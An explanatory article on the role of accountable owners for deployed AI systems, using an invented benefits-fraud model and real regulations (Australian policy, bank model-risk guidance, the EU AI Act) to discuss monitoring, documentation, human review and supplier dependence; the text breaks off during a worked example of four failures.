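# Accountable owners of deployed AI systems: monitoring, documentation and human review

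## The people and stages behind a deployed AI system

An accountable owner is a named person, inside an organisation that uses an AI system, who answers for how the organisation monitors, documents and reviews the system and keeps people in control of it. The role covers systems already in use, and by that point engineers, managers, lawyers and front-line staff have all made choices about the system, often in different organisations and years apart.

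The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, set out principles for AI in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The Recommendation applies the term "AI system" to any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This broad definition includes chatbots as well as simple statistical models that sort forms.

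A simple invented example shows who does what. A public agency pays benefits, and some of the claims it receives are improper because, for example, the claimant has hidden income or has moved away without reporting it. Staff cannot look closely at every claim, so the agency buys a model that scores each one for risk and flags the riskiest for a fraud check. The company that built the model is the developer ("provider" in EU law). The agency, which uses the model under its own authority, is the deployer.

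### From design to retirement

The OECD divides the life of an AI system into planning and design, data collection, model building, testing, deployment, operation with monitoring, and retirement. These phases often overlap or repeat, and the decision to retire a system can come at any point during operation. The OECD has no separate phase for purchasing, though that is the first big decision for an agency that buys its model.

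Before the sale, the developer does nearly all the work. Its engineers decide what the model should predict, gather old claims with known outcomes, train the model on some of them and count its errors on the rest. Some of these choices affect the agency for as long as it uses the model. If the old outcomes come only from cases that inspectors chose to investigate, the model's predictions will reflect the inspectors' habits in choosing cases as well as the signs of fraud.

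When the agency buys the model, its managers have to say what problem they want solved, ask for the test results, and settle who may change the model, how much notice the agency gets and what data it can see. During deployment, the agency's own technical staff connect the model to the claims software. Someone picks the cut-off score above which a claim goes for checking, and someone senior approves the launch.

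Once the system is running, a caseworker acts as the human reviewer, opening each flagged claim and deciding whether to pay it. The reviewer sees one case at a time, so the owner has to look at the pattern across thousands. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sorts this work into layers. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient works in the real-time layer. A system designer who watches results across many patients, and eventually retrains the model, works in the systemic layer. A compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties. The scheme is a proposal that grew out of a 2025 research seminar. It fits a bought system a little awkwardly because, at the benefits agency, the person who notices that results are getting worse and the person able to retrain the model have different employers.

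The claimant does none of this work but may have to find documents, wait for money or appeal. The OECD uses "AI actors" for those who play an active part in a system's lifecycle, and "stakeholders" for both those actors and everyone the system affects, including the claimant. Regulators, auditors and courts are outside both organisations and set rules in advance or investigate afterwards.

When the developer issues a new version or the agency moves the cut-off, part of the testing needs to be repeated. When the agency retires the system, someone must switch the model off, decide which records to keep, and work out how staff will choose claims to check without it.

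Britain has a real system much like the invented one. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from the Department for Work and Pensions, describes a model that gives risk scores to requests for an advance on Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age. The record lists no outside supplier, so the department is both developer and deployer. The record identifies the senior responsible owner by post, as the Head of the Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service. High-risk requests go to an employee who decides whether to pay. The employee does not see the risk score and does not know whether the model sent the case, because the department mixes in a control group of other requests. Claimants can appeal as they would against any payment decision. The department retrains the model if its performance drops significantly or a fairness assessment finds statistical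 disparities. It withholds the model's design and most details of its data, which limits what outsiders can check.

### Precision and recall

The invented agency receives 10,000 claims a month, of which 400 are improper. The model flags 800 claims, and 300 of those are improper. The other 100 improper claims go through unflagged.

| | Improper | In order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 500 | 800 |
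| Not flagged | 100 | 9,100 | 9,200 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged claims that are improper, here 300 of 800, or 37.5%. Recall is the share of improper claims that the model flags, here 300 of 400, or 75%. Low precision burdens claimants, since five out of every eight people whose claims get a fraud check have claimed correctly. When recall is low, the public loses money to improper claims that the model misses.

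Plain accuracy, the share of all claims that the model sorts correctly, is a poor substitute for either. Here it is 94%, because the model correctly leaves 9,100 claims alone and flags 300 fraudulent ones. But a model that never flagged anything would be 96% accurate and catch no fraud, so the agency can learn very little from a salesman's claim of 94% accuracy.

Comparing the model with random selection is more useful. If staff picked 800 claims at random, they would expect to find about 32 improper ones. The model finds 300, roughly nine times as many. The Department for Work and Pensions tests its own model in a similar way, by comparing decisions on high-risk requests with those on a random control group, and estimates that the model is around three times as effective as random selection. The invented example therefore assumes a better model, by this measure, than the Department's.

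Lowering the cut-off score would flag more claims, which would normally raise recall and lower precision. The right balance depends on what happens to people whose claims are flagged. If a caseworker only reads the file, the 500 mistaken flags take up staff time, but if the payment is stopped, 500 households go without their money. Choosing the cut-off is therefore a policy decision, even when a technician enters the number.

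Precision is also easier for the agency to measure than recall. Staff can calculate precision from the checks they already make on flagged claims. To estimate recall, they must also check claims the model did not flag. Only about one in 92 of those is improper, so staff would have to check about 920 files to find ten improper claims.

### Why approval at launch is not enough

Whoever approves the launch relies on figures from earlier testing. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that testing before launch mostly happens in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. They drew on three workshops and 87 papers. Their material is largely what practitioners and researchers report, so it is better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often.

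One problem is drift, in which the inputs change, or the link between inputs and correct answers changes, and the model becomes less accurate. Even a harmless change can make a model's measured performance worse. Suppose that the invented agency simplifies its forms and improper claims fall from 400 a month to 200. The model still catches three quarters of them, which is now 150, and still wrongly flags about 5% of the claims that are in order, which is now 510. Precision drops from 37.5% to about 23%, although the model is the same and the launch paperwork still shows the old figure. The agency may also be slow to notice because, as Rao and colleagues report, the true answers needed to check a model in use often arrive late, cost a lot or never come.

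Suppliers also introduce changes. Workshop participants described the strain of keeping up with rapid vendor releases and making sure that new features fit policy before they go live. Staff also change how AI is used. Some workers who have an approved AI tool still take certain queries to AI services on their personal accounts, where their employer cannot see them. At the benefits agency, a caseworker in a hurry might start treating a high score as a reason to refuse a claim, or the debt team might use the scores to decide whom to chase first, although the launch approval covered neither use.

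A system can also perform worse in use than it did in a trial. According to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), a pilot of a British model for housing benefit found wrong payments in two of every three high-risk cases. After three years of use, the figure was one in three. Big Brother Watch campaigns against systems of this kind, but it took the later figure from the Department for Work and Pensions' own data. The figures alone do not show why the rate fell.

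A better-documented case shows how a process can come to differ from the one that was approved. It involved record matching rather than AI, and staff made each decision by hand, but the organisational problem is the same. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by Britain's public spending auditor, the National Audit Office, describes how the tax authority HMRC looked for people still drawing Child Benefit after leaving the country. In a 2024 pilot, the Home Office matched claimants against airline passenger data. Those data record plans to travel, so a cancelled trip could look like a departure. Experienced staff therefore first searched payroll tax records for signs that the claimant still worked in Britain, and this check removed 12% of the matches.

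The pilot went well, and a cross-government board backed a wider rollout. But the experienced staff were not available in time, so HMRC used temporary staff. It judged the payroll check too hard for them and moved it to the end of the process, after the payment had stopped. A workshop of operations staff, analysts and policy staff made that decision in May 2025, according to the National Audit Office. The same workshop replaced a six-page letter to people who had travelled to the European Economic Area with a 14-page one containing over 70 questions. The travel search also grew from the previous 12 months to the previous five years. HMRC had not planned this and noticed only after the rollout had begun. Before final approval in July, HMRC did not tell the board about the changes it was planning, and no rule clearly required it to.

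Between August and October 2025, HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. The National Audit Office estimated that 38% of the matches investigated were ineligible, compared with 54% in the pilot. It warned that the two stages are hard to compare, and HMRC attributes the difference to its later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. In a letter to MPs, HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), reported that about 14,400 of the claimants were eligible and about 9,300 were not.

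### Responsibility, accountability and liability

People use the words responsibility, accountability and liability loosely, and the OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* notes that their meanings vary between languages and cultures. According to the OECD, responsibility can refer to a causal link between someone and an outcome. Inside organisations, the responsible person is usually the one who does the task, and this narrower sense is the useful one here. The accountable person has to explain why the task was done as it was and, after a bad outcome, act to get a better one next time. Liability is the legal consequence, such as a debt, a fine or an order to pay damages.

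In the Child Benefit case, responsibility, accountability and legal consequences fell on different parties. The workshop staff were responsible for moving the payroll check because they made the decision. As chief executive, Marks was accountable and had to explain the affair to a parliamentary committee. Marks agreed that HMRC had made errors and undertook to carry out all of the auditor's recommendations. HMRC as a body bore the legal consequences, since it owed eligible families the benefit it had withheld, which it paid with arrears. By April 2026 it had also paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, but under its own redress policy, so that sum is little guide to what a court might have ordered.

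HMRC's internal auditors found that the exercise had no Senior Responsible Owner, the British civil service's name for the one person who answers for a project. This left a gap in accountability between the workshop and the chief executive. By HMRC's account, staff had felt "empowered" to settle the changes themselves, and nobody formally assessed the risks. The auditors concluded that the lack of an owner had harmed HMRC's decisions. That judgement was made in hindsight, and an owner short of trained staff might have approved the same change, but a named person would then have been responsible for approving it.

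Rudzicz (2025), in the university lecture *Responsible AI by Design*, offers a quick test: if nobody can put one name next to a consequential decision, the organisation has a governance process but no accountability. The named person can change from stage to stage. In Rudzicz's chart, a "product owner" answers for data, deployment and retirement, and a "model owner" answers for training, evaluation and monitoring, while engineers and data staff do most of the work. Governments also differ on the form of the role. The Australian Government's *Standard for accountability*, for example, allows agencies to split it between business and technology areas.

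Naming an owner does little good unless that person has the power to act. The OECD ties each party's duty to manage risk to its role and "ability to act", and Gaube and colleagues warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. At the benefits agency, an owner who cannot pause the model, pay for extra checks or get an answer from the developer could not reduce the 500 mistaken flags each month, even if they could explain them.

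## What an accountable owner is and who is given the role

Few rules use the phrase "accountable owner", and the titles they do use cover quite different jobs. Four tests help show whether a title amounts to the role. First, the owner must be a named person, so that colleagues and investigators know whom to ask. Second, that person must answer for a specific system, or for one use of it, because an executive who answers for AI across a whole department is unlikely to notice that one model's precision fell last month. Third, the duties must be in writing, or the owner can plausibly say after a failure that monitoring was someone else's job. Fourth, the owner needs the authority to act on monitoring results. HMRC's Child Benefit exercise failed the first test because it had no Senior Responsible Owner. Most of the roles that governments and regulators have created do better, though they tend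 to be vague about authority.

### Australia's accountable use case owner

Australia's federal government has a role that comes close to the definition. Version 2.0 of its policy for the responsible use of AI in government, run by the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), took effect in December 2025. The DTA's *Strategy and oversight* requires each agency to designate an "accountable use case owner" for every AI use within the policy's scope. Agencies have until December 2026 to do this, so it is too early to know how well the role works.

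Under the Australian Government's accountability standard, the owner must have the AI use entered in the agency's register, carry out an impact assessment, monitor and evaluate the use regularly, and revalidate the assessment when required. Further duties apply if the use is rated high for inherent risk, meaning the risk before any safeguards. The owner should also make sure that an auditor can trace decisions and changes through the records.

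A more senior person, the accountable official, answers for carrying out the policy across the agency. The official keeps the register of owners, tells the DTA when the agency decides to deploy a high-risk use, and is the DTA's point of contact. The official can use the register to find the owner who knows a given system. The standard has no rule for cases where the two disagree about whether a use should go ahead.

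The 2024 version of the policy required only the agency-wide official. The DTA's *Standard for accountable officials* stated that the policy did not make these officials responsible for their agency's AI uses, although an agency could choose to add that duty. An agency could therefore comply fully without making anyone responsible for any particular system. The new version closes that gap, at least formally.

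The standard also gives agencies considerable freedom. They can split the role, and it recommends that they consider sharing it with their technology area. Accountability can move to someone else as the system goes from trial to routine use. Owners can also delegate to other suitable staff, but the wording covers only their *actions*. On a natural reading, an analyst can run the monthly check, but the owner is still accountable for whether it is run.

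The standard is weakest on authority. Agencies should choose accountable officials who have the "authority and influence" to drive the policy, but the standard has no equivalent provision for use case owners. The owner of a high-risk use must be able to identify and manage risks, which may imply some power to change or pause the use. For other uses, an agency could name a junior project manager with no budget and still comply with the standard as written.

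### The model owner in banking

Banks have had a similar role for longer. They use models to set credit limits, price loans and estimate losses, and a wrong or misused model can cost a bank a lot of money. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and another US bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued joint guidance on this "model risk". Bankers usually call the guidance SR 11-7. A third regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted it in 2017.

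In the text published by the FDIC (2024), the model owner has "ultimate accountability for model use and performance" within the bank's policies. The owner should ensure that staff develop, implement and use the model properly, that it has been validated and approved, and that validators get the information they need. Owners should also promptly identify new or changed models. These duties apply to one model at a time, and nearly all of them would make sense for the benefits agency.

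SR 11-7 did not require the owner to be one person. It suggested that a bank's inventory of models name the individuals responsible for development and validation, but did not suggest naming the owner. It also gave the bank's risk-control staff the explicit power to restrict a model. This is sensible because the owner usually works in the business unit that profits from the model and may be slow to stop it.

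On 17 April 2026 the three regulators replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) does not contain the term "model owner". It describes sound governance as setting out the "individual(s) responsible for key activities", from development through validation to monitoring. This is slightly firmer than SR 11-7 about naming people but considerably weaker about ownership, because a bank could name a different person for each activity and have nobody accountable for the model as a whole. The new guidance also drops the line giving control staff the authority to restrict models, and keeps only a general expectation that the experts who challenge a model have enough standing to bring about changes.

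SR 26-2 also sets no enforceable standards. The regulators say they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, although they may still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It does not cover generative AI or AI agents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, promised a request for information on banks' use of AI.

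In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework, aimed mainly at generative AI and agents, which includes the question of who is accountable for a system's use. But the law firm Morrison Foerster notes that the framework does not establish supervisory expectations for banks (*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the current US administration's term for AI in general.) A US bank that keeps its model owners therefore does so largely by choice.

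British regulators have kept the role and define it more tightly. *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023) was issued by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. Since May 2024 it has applied to banks and similar firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The PRA defines the model owner as "the individual accountable" for a model's development, implementation and use, and says firms should document an owner for every model. The owner is responsible for monitoring the model's performance against limits approved by the board, getting it validated as thoroughly as its risk requires, and keeping its inventory entry accurate. A senior manager is accountable for the bank's whole model risk management framework, under Britain's wider regime of personal accountability in finance.

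These roles still apply. The PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) record a small change in April 2026 to the timetable for newly approved firms, but none to the provisions on owners. The principles also cover AI models. In a letter to the Chancellor, the Bank of England's Breeden and Woods say they discussed AI with the chief risk officers of some of the largest firms as part of implementing SS1/23.

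Canada's version covers more institutions but defines the owner more loosely. *Guideline E-23*, from the country's financial regulator, OSFI, takes effect on 1 May 2027 for all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, and expressly covers AI. It defines the owner as the "unit(s) or individual(s)" responsible for coordinating a model's development, deployment, monitoring and paperwork. A whole department can therefore be the owner, and "coordinating" is a weaker word than "accountable". OSFI is clearer than the Americans, though, about who decides whether a model can be used. A separate model approver has that authority, after an independent reviewer has examined the model. Institutions must record the owner of every model they identify, even those with negligible risk.

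Australia makes an owner accountable for a use of AI, whereas the banking rules make one accountable for a model. The difference matters when one model has several uses. Suppose the benefits agency's debt team starts using the fraud scores to decide whom to pursue first. Under the Australian approach, this is arguably a new use, which needs its own assessment and owner if it falls within the policy. Under the banking approach, the existing owner has to notice the model's second purpose. The PRA partly addresses this by also making model users accountable for keeping to the intended purpose and taking the model's known limits into account. For a general-purpose chatbot, which one organisation may use for hundreds of tasks, an owner for each significant use seems more practical than one owner for the chatbot.

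### International and voluntary standards

Organisations outside banking and government often turn to voluntary standards, which require less. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI against which organisations can seek certification. It requires top management to assign responsibilities and authorities for the relevant roles and communicate them within the organisation. Someone must be responsible for ensuring that the management system meets the standard and for reporting on its performance to top management, with the authority to do both. Under a separate control, the organisation must define and allocate AI roles according to its needs. A company could probably meet these requirements with one head of AI governance and no owner for any individual system.

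NIST takes a similar approach in its AI Risk Management Framework, also from 2023. It says that organisations should document who does what in managing AI risks, and that executive leaders should take responsibility for decisions about those risks. It also asks organisations to assign responsibility for overriding, disengaging or deactivating a system whose performance or results do not fit its intended use, though it does not ask for that responsibility to sit with a single named person.

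| Rule and role | Named person | Specific system | Stated duties | Authority to act | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, use case owner | Yes, but agencies may split the role | Yes, each use in scope | Yes | Not stated | Mandatory for agencies |
| Australia, accountable official | Yes, one or several | No, whole agency | Yes, for the policy | Over the policy's implementation | Mandatory for agencies |
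| US SR 11-7, model owner | Implied | Yes, each model | Yes | Control staff can restrict use | Guidance, replaced April 2026 |
| US SR 26-2, responsible individuals | Yes, for each key activity | Partly | Left to the bank | Not assigned to an owner | Not enforceable |
| Canada E-23, model owner | Person or unit | Yes, each model | Yes | Separate approver | Guideline, from May 2027 |
| UK SS1/23, model owner | Yes | Yes, each model | Yes | Control functions may restrict use | Supervisory expectation |
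| ISO/IEC 42001, AI roles | Left to the organisation | No | In outline | Management must assign it | Voluntary |
| NIST framework, AI roles | Left to the organisation | No | In outline | Someone must be able to deactivate | Voluntary |

The British model owner comes closest to passing all four tests, but the PRA mentions the power to restrict a model in its description of the control functions, not of the owner.

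### Roles that are easy to confuse with the owner

A chief AI officer works across the whole organisation. In 2025 the White House budget office told US federal agencies, in memorandum M-25-21, to retain or designate one to promote AI and coordinate its use and risk management. The post resembles Australia's accountable official more than its use case owner. The officer can still have real power over a single system, because the memorandum allows them to waive some of the required safeguards for a particular high-impact use if they give written reasons. The officer is answerable for the waiver, but somebody else still has to monitor the system. In a small organisation one person might do both jobs, and the register should then name that person for each system.

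A data protection officer advises an organisation on privacy law and checks whether it complies. To protect the officer's independence, EU law bars the employer from giving instructions on how to carry out those tasks and from assigning other duties that create a conflict of interest. In the 2023 *X-FAB Dresden* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that there can be such a conflict when the officer's other duties include deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data. An owner who decides what a fraud score is for and which data feed it is making much the same decisions. An organisation that makes its data protection officer the owner of such a system may therefore well be breaking the law.

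Independence also means separating the owner from the validator, the person who tests whether a model is sound. SR 11-7 asked banks to use validators who had no responsibility for developing or using the model and no stake in the result, and the PRA expects something similar. If the owner at the benefits agency had promised ministers a certain sum in savings, they might, in good faith, find reasons to excuse a disappointing test. Complete separation is hard for a small organisation, and SR 11-7 allowed developers and users to do some of the testing themselves if an independent party then reviewed it critically. SR 26-2 goes further and treats the rigour of the review as more important than the reviewer's position in the organisation. The PRA and OSFI both let the owner also be the model's developer or user, so the separation they require is mainly between validation and these other roles.

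The case reviewer, such as the caseworker who opens a flagged claim, is responsible for individual decisions. In the PRA's terms, a reviewer who relies on the model's output is a model user and has to bear the model's limits in mind. That is difficult for the staff who decide on Universal Credit advances, because they never see the risk score. Hiding the score may well make the decision fairer, but a reviewer who knows so little about the model's part in a case cannot allow for its weaknesses, so the owner must.

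### Shared roles, departures and missing powers

At the DTA, two people share the role. ANU Cybernetics' tracker page *Digital Transformation Agency* reproduces the agency's public statement on AI, which says that each computer system has a system owner and each AI use has an executive sponsor. The two are "together responsible" for safe implementation, for monitoring how well the system works, for legal compliance, and for finding and reducing possible harm. Both answer to the agency's executive board.

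There is a good argument for involving two people. A business manager knows what a stopped payment does to a family but may not be able to read a chart of drift, and a technical manager may have the opposite problem. But each can reasonably assume the other is doing the monitoring. Whether a shared role passes the named-person test depends on how the organisation divides it. If the technical manager answers for the data feeds and the monthly accuracy figures, and the business manager for the cut-off score and the treatment of claimants, each duty has one named owner. If both are named for the whole list, as in the DTA's statement, each may tell an investigator that checking the figures was the other's job. The board can settle such a dispute, but probably only after something has gone wrong. Where duties cannot be divided cleanly, one of the two should have the final say, and the register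 should record which one.

Departures cause a more mundane problem, which the same statement illustrates. The DTA used to list its chief technology officer as one of two accountable officials. By May 2026 it had replaced that entry with the manager of its AI branch, but the page still listed two tasks as belonging to "the CTO", and a later edit did not correct this. The tasks were minor ones about coordination and encouragement, and staff may well have known who had taken them over. But an outsider could not tell from the page who was responsible for them, even though the DTA is the agency that runs the policy.

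An entry that names a post stays correct when a new person takes over. The Department for Work and Pensions, for example, lists the head of a service as senior responsible owner. But a post can be empty for months without anyone noticing that the system has no owner. Naming a person makes the gap visible, if somebody checks the list. The Australian register requires a name and an email address. Agencies must tell the DTA when an accountable official changes, but the standard has no such rule for use case owners, and agencies submit the register only every six months. The DTA's copy could therefore show a departed owner for about six months.

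It is safer to record the post, the person who holds it and the date they took over. The date matters because a new owner cannot fairly be held responsible for a cut-off that someone else chose two years earlier, but can be held responsible for leaving it unchanged since taking over. The departing owner's manager is the obvious person to stand in until a successor accepts the role. If nobody stands in, the system has no accountable owner during that time, even if the register still lists one.

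The hardest case is an owner who cannot switch the system off. Many of the banking owners in the table are in this position, since the explicit power to restrict a model lies with control staff or an approver. Failing them on the fourth test for this reason seems too strict, because an owner who can demand a decision from the control staff and get one within hours has workable authority. The control staff may even stop a model sooner than its owner would, since they have less to gain from it. The essential requirement is that someone is obliged to respond when the owner sees a fault.

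Formal authority to stop a system may not be enough either. If the invented benefits agency switched its model off and picked the same number of claims at random, some 268 more improper claims would get through each month. An owner who may switch the model off but has no authority to accept that loss will probably hesitate, and so will one with no fallback ready. Contingency plans make it realistic to stop a system. OSFI expects institutions to have them for a model that fails or becomes unavailable, and SR 11-7 called for banks to plan for losing a supplier's model.

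Sometimes the supplier runs the model on its own computers, and nobody at the agency can turn it off. The owner may still be able to stop the agency from acting on the scores, which protects claimants just as well. An owner who cannot do even that needs a quick way to reach someone who can.

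## How the owner's duties differ from the developer's

An owner who needs the supplier to switch a model off usually depends on the same supplier for its design, training data and updates. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains the most detailed written division of duties between owner and supplier. Most of these duties concern high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for benefits. If the invented benefits agency were in an EU country, its fraud model would probably be high-risk.

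### Who does what under the AI Act

Roughly, the developer has to build a sound system and explain how to use it, and the deployer has to use it as explained and monitor how it performs. The table lists the main duties. The deployer's column follows the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, the European Commission's online copy of the provision.

| Task | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Design and testing | Manages foreseeable risks; reaches suitable accuracy and robustness | No design duties |
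| Data | Chooses suitable training and test data | Ensures input data are relevant and representative, as far as it controls them |
| Documents | Writes technical documentation and instructions for use | Follows the instructions; keeps the system's logs |
| Human oversight | Builds in oversight measures or specifies them | Assigns competent people with authority and support |
| After launch | Collects and analyses performance data | Monitors its own use; reports problems |
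| People affected | Tells the deployer how performance varies between groups | Tells workers, and the people it makes decisions about |

Public authorities must also check that a system is in the EU's database, and may not use it if it is missing.

Deployers must monitor a system "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the developer writes. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that this duty is only as demanding as those instructions. If the benefits agency's supplier asks only for a weekly check that the software is running, the agency could arguably comply without ever calculating precision, so a good owner will have to do more than the Act requires.

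Article 26 places its duties on the deploying organisation, which can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaching them. It involves individuals mainly by requiring the organisation to assign human oversight to suitable people. Those people could be a rota of caseworkers, each overseeing the system for one shift. No individual has to answer for the system as a whole, so an agency could comply fully and still have no accountable owner.

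The EU expects more of developers that build the most powerful general-purpose models, for which it has a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), these companies must assign "risk ownership" internally, separately from oversight, monitoring and assurance. They must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. A deployer could copy this arrangement on a smaller scale, but Article 26 does not require it.

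### When the duties begin

Deployers do not have to comply with Article 26 yet. The EU had planned to apply it to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools and the benefits model, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in products such as medical devices. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

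If the benefits agency starts using its model before December 2027, it has until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless a significant design change makes the duties apply sooner. This deadline covers only systems intended for public authorities. A private employer's old hiring tool can stay outside the high-risk rules as long as its design does not change significantly. The amendment's preamble extends this to new copies of an old product, so a company could buy a hiring tool in 2029 and have no Article 26 duties if the developer sold the first copy in 2027. This gives developers a reason to avoid significant changes to old designs, including some that need improving.

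### When a deployer becomes the provider

A deployer can take on the developer's legal duties without meaning to. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer counts as the provider if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. Among other duties, it must then ensure that the system passes a conformity assessment, the formal check against the Act's requirements. The original developer stops being the provider of that particular system, although a contract can allocate the duties differently after rebranding.

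A modification is substantial if the developer's original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance or changes the assessed purpose. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department later uses the tool to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance data, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Schnurr thinks these changes probably amount to a substantial modification.

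Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might extend the tool to all its vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications, or lower the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings screen. Each change could affect who gets a job, and its classification depends largely on which changes the developer anticipated in its assessment. The benefits agency faces the same uncertainty when it moves its cut-off score. The owner can reduce this uncertainty by asking the supplier to state in writing the range of cut-offs that the assessment covered.

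General-purpose chatbots have no such assessment to compare against. According to Schnurr, a company that builds a CV-ranking tool on top of one becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It is unclear whether the same applies if HR staff merely ask the company's chatbot to summarise CVs and compare candidates. Schnurr worries that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers. The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in the answer. Still, the concern seems reasonable, since few employers could carry out a developer's duties for a chatbot they only rent.

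Under the 2026 amendment, the original developer must give a deployer that becomes a provider adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. An ordinary deployer has no equivalent right, so an agency that takes on a provider's legal duties may be entitled to learn more about a model than one that only uses it. But the developer owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. An owner whose colleagues want to adapt a chatbot for benefit decisions should check for that exclusion first.

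A line in the terms of service excluding high-risk uses may not protect a developer whose marketing promotes them. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), such a system would be high-risk from the start, with the original developer as its provider. These guidelines are a non-binding draft, and the Commission is preparing separate ones on Article 25.

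### Whether deployers must carry out the specified oversight

The Act lets developers meet part of their oversight duty by specifying measures for the deployer to carry out. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that deployers are not required to carry out these measures. In their view, the general duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight mechanisms, and the monitoring duty requires deployers only to observe the system passively and suspend its use when serious risks arise. If they are right, a developer could specify careful human checks and the deployer could lawfully ignore them.

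The wording of Article 26 makes this hard to accept in full. Paragraph 1 requires deployers to take appropriate measures to ensure that they use the system according to its instructions, which must include the oversight measures under Article 13. Paragraph 2 requires deployers to assign people to oversight, and paragraph 3 preserves their freedom to organise resources for "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". This phrase implies that deployers will implement the measures but can decide how. Suppose the instructions require a caseworker to open every flagged claim before the agency stops a payment. The agency can choose the caseworkers and their hours, but it is not following the instructions if it stops payments automatically.

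The argument has some force. Paragraph 3 protects a freedom and does not itself impose a duty, and legislators could have written that deployers "shall implement" the measures. The word "appropriate" in paragraph 1 also leaves room for dispute. Vague instructions are probably the bigger problem, since a recommendation to review flagged claims "where feasible" commits the agency to very little. No court has settled the point, but the amendment added Article 26 to the provisions on which the Commission must issue guidelines. Until those guidelines appear, an owner would be wise to treat the specified measures as binding and to ask the supplier which, if any, are optional.

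### Depending on the supplier

Even a conscientious owner has to work with what the developer discloses. The developer writes its technical documentation for regulators and outside assessors, and the agency may receive only the instructions for use. From these, the agency may learn little about which old claims the developer used to train the model or how inspectors had picked them.

US banks have the same difficulty with models they buy. The Federal Reserve's SR 26-2 acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data and methods, but advises banks to apply the same principles they apply to their own models. It says banks should understand the product's design, development data and performance, and have someone inside or outside the bank validate it. They should also keep comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and document and justify any changes they make to fit their own business. SR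 26-2 has no advice for a bank whose vendor refuses to describe the data. For a buyer in that position, such as the benefits agency, comparing outputs with outcomes is the most useful of these steps, because the agency already holds the results of its own checks. The comparison can show that the model works badly for some claimants, though often not why.

Updates are a separate problem. The Act requires the instructions to describe changes that the developer had planned at the time of the original assessment, but it does not expressly require notice to customers of every later change. Even an update that improves one system can cause problems in another. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one vendor's system to score patients' risk before surgery, and another vendor's system uses those scores to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its model and makes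 it more accurate for elderly patients. This slightly changes what the scores mean, so the unchanged ward system may miss patients who are getting worse. The first vendor may not know that the second system exists, so the hospital is best placed to spot the danger.

A contract can fill some of these gaps. The amended Article 25 already requires a written agreement between the developer of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components, including any underlying AI model. It does not require one between the developer and the deployer, so the benefits agency would have to negotiate its own terms. The most useful would probably be:

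- a description of the training data, including where they came from, the years they cover and their known gaps;
- notice of, say, 30 days before any change to the model, with new test results, and an exception for urgent security fixes;
- a version number with every score, and the right to go back to the previous version for a few months;
- access to the scores themselves, and permission for an independent tester to examine the system;
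- a deadline for answering fault reports, and a way to have the service stopped at any hour.

A small agency that buys a standard product may get few of these. It can still keep a fixed set of old claims and run them through the model every week. If the model normally gives the same score to the same claim, a change in the scores means somebody has altered something. This check is less reliable for a chatbot, whose answers often vary anyway.

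### Four failures at the benefits agency

Suppose four things go wrong at the agency in different months. The owner has to explain each one and get it fixed, whichever organisation caused it.

In January, the owner discovers that the model is unfair to people in shared housing, because it was trained on old cases from inspectors who tended to investigate such people. They make a tenth of all claims but receive 200 of the 500 mistaken flags. If improper claims are equally common in both groups, the model wrongly flags about 21% of proper claims from shared housing and 3.5% of the rest. The developer is mainly responsible for this design flaw, because it chose the training data and should have checked them for bias. The agency would share the blame if it had supplied the old cases without explaining how inspectors chose them, or if it knew about the problem and was still using the model unchanged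 in June.

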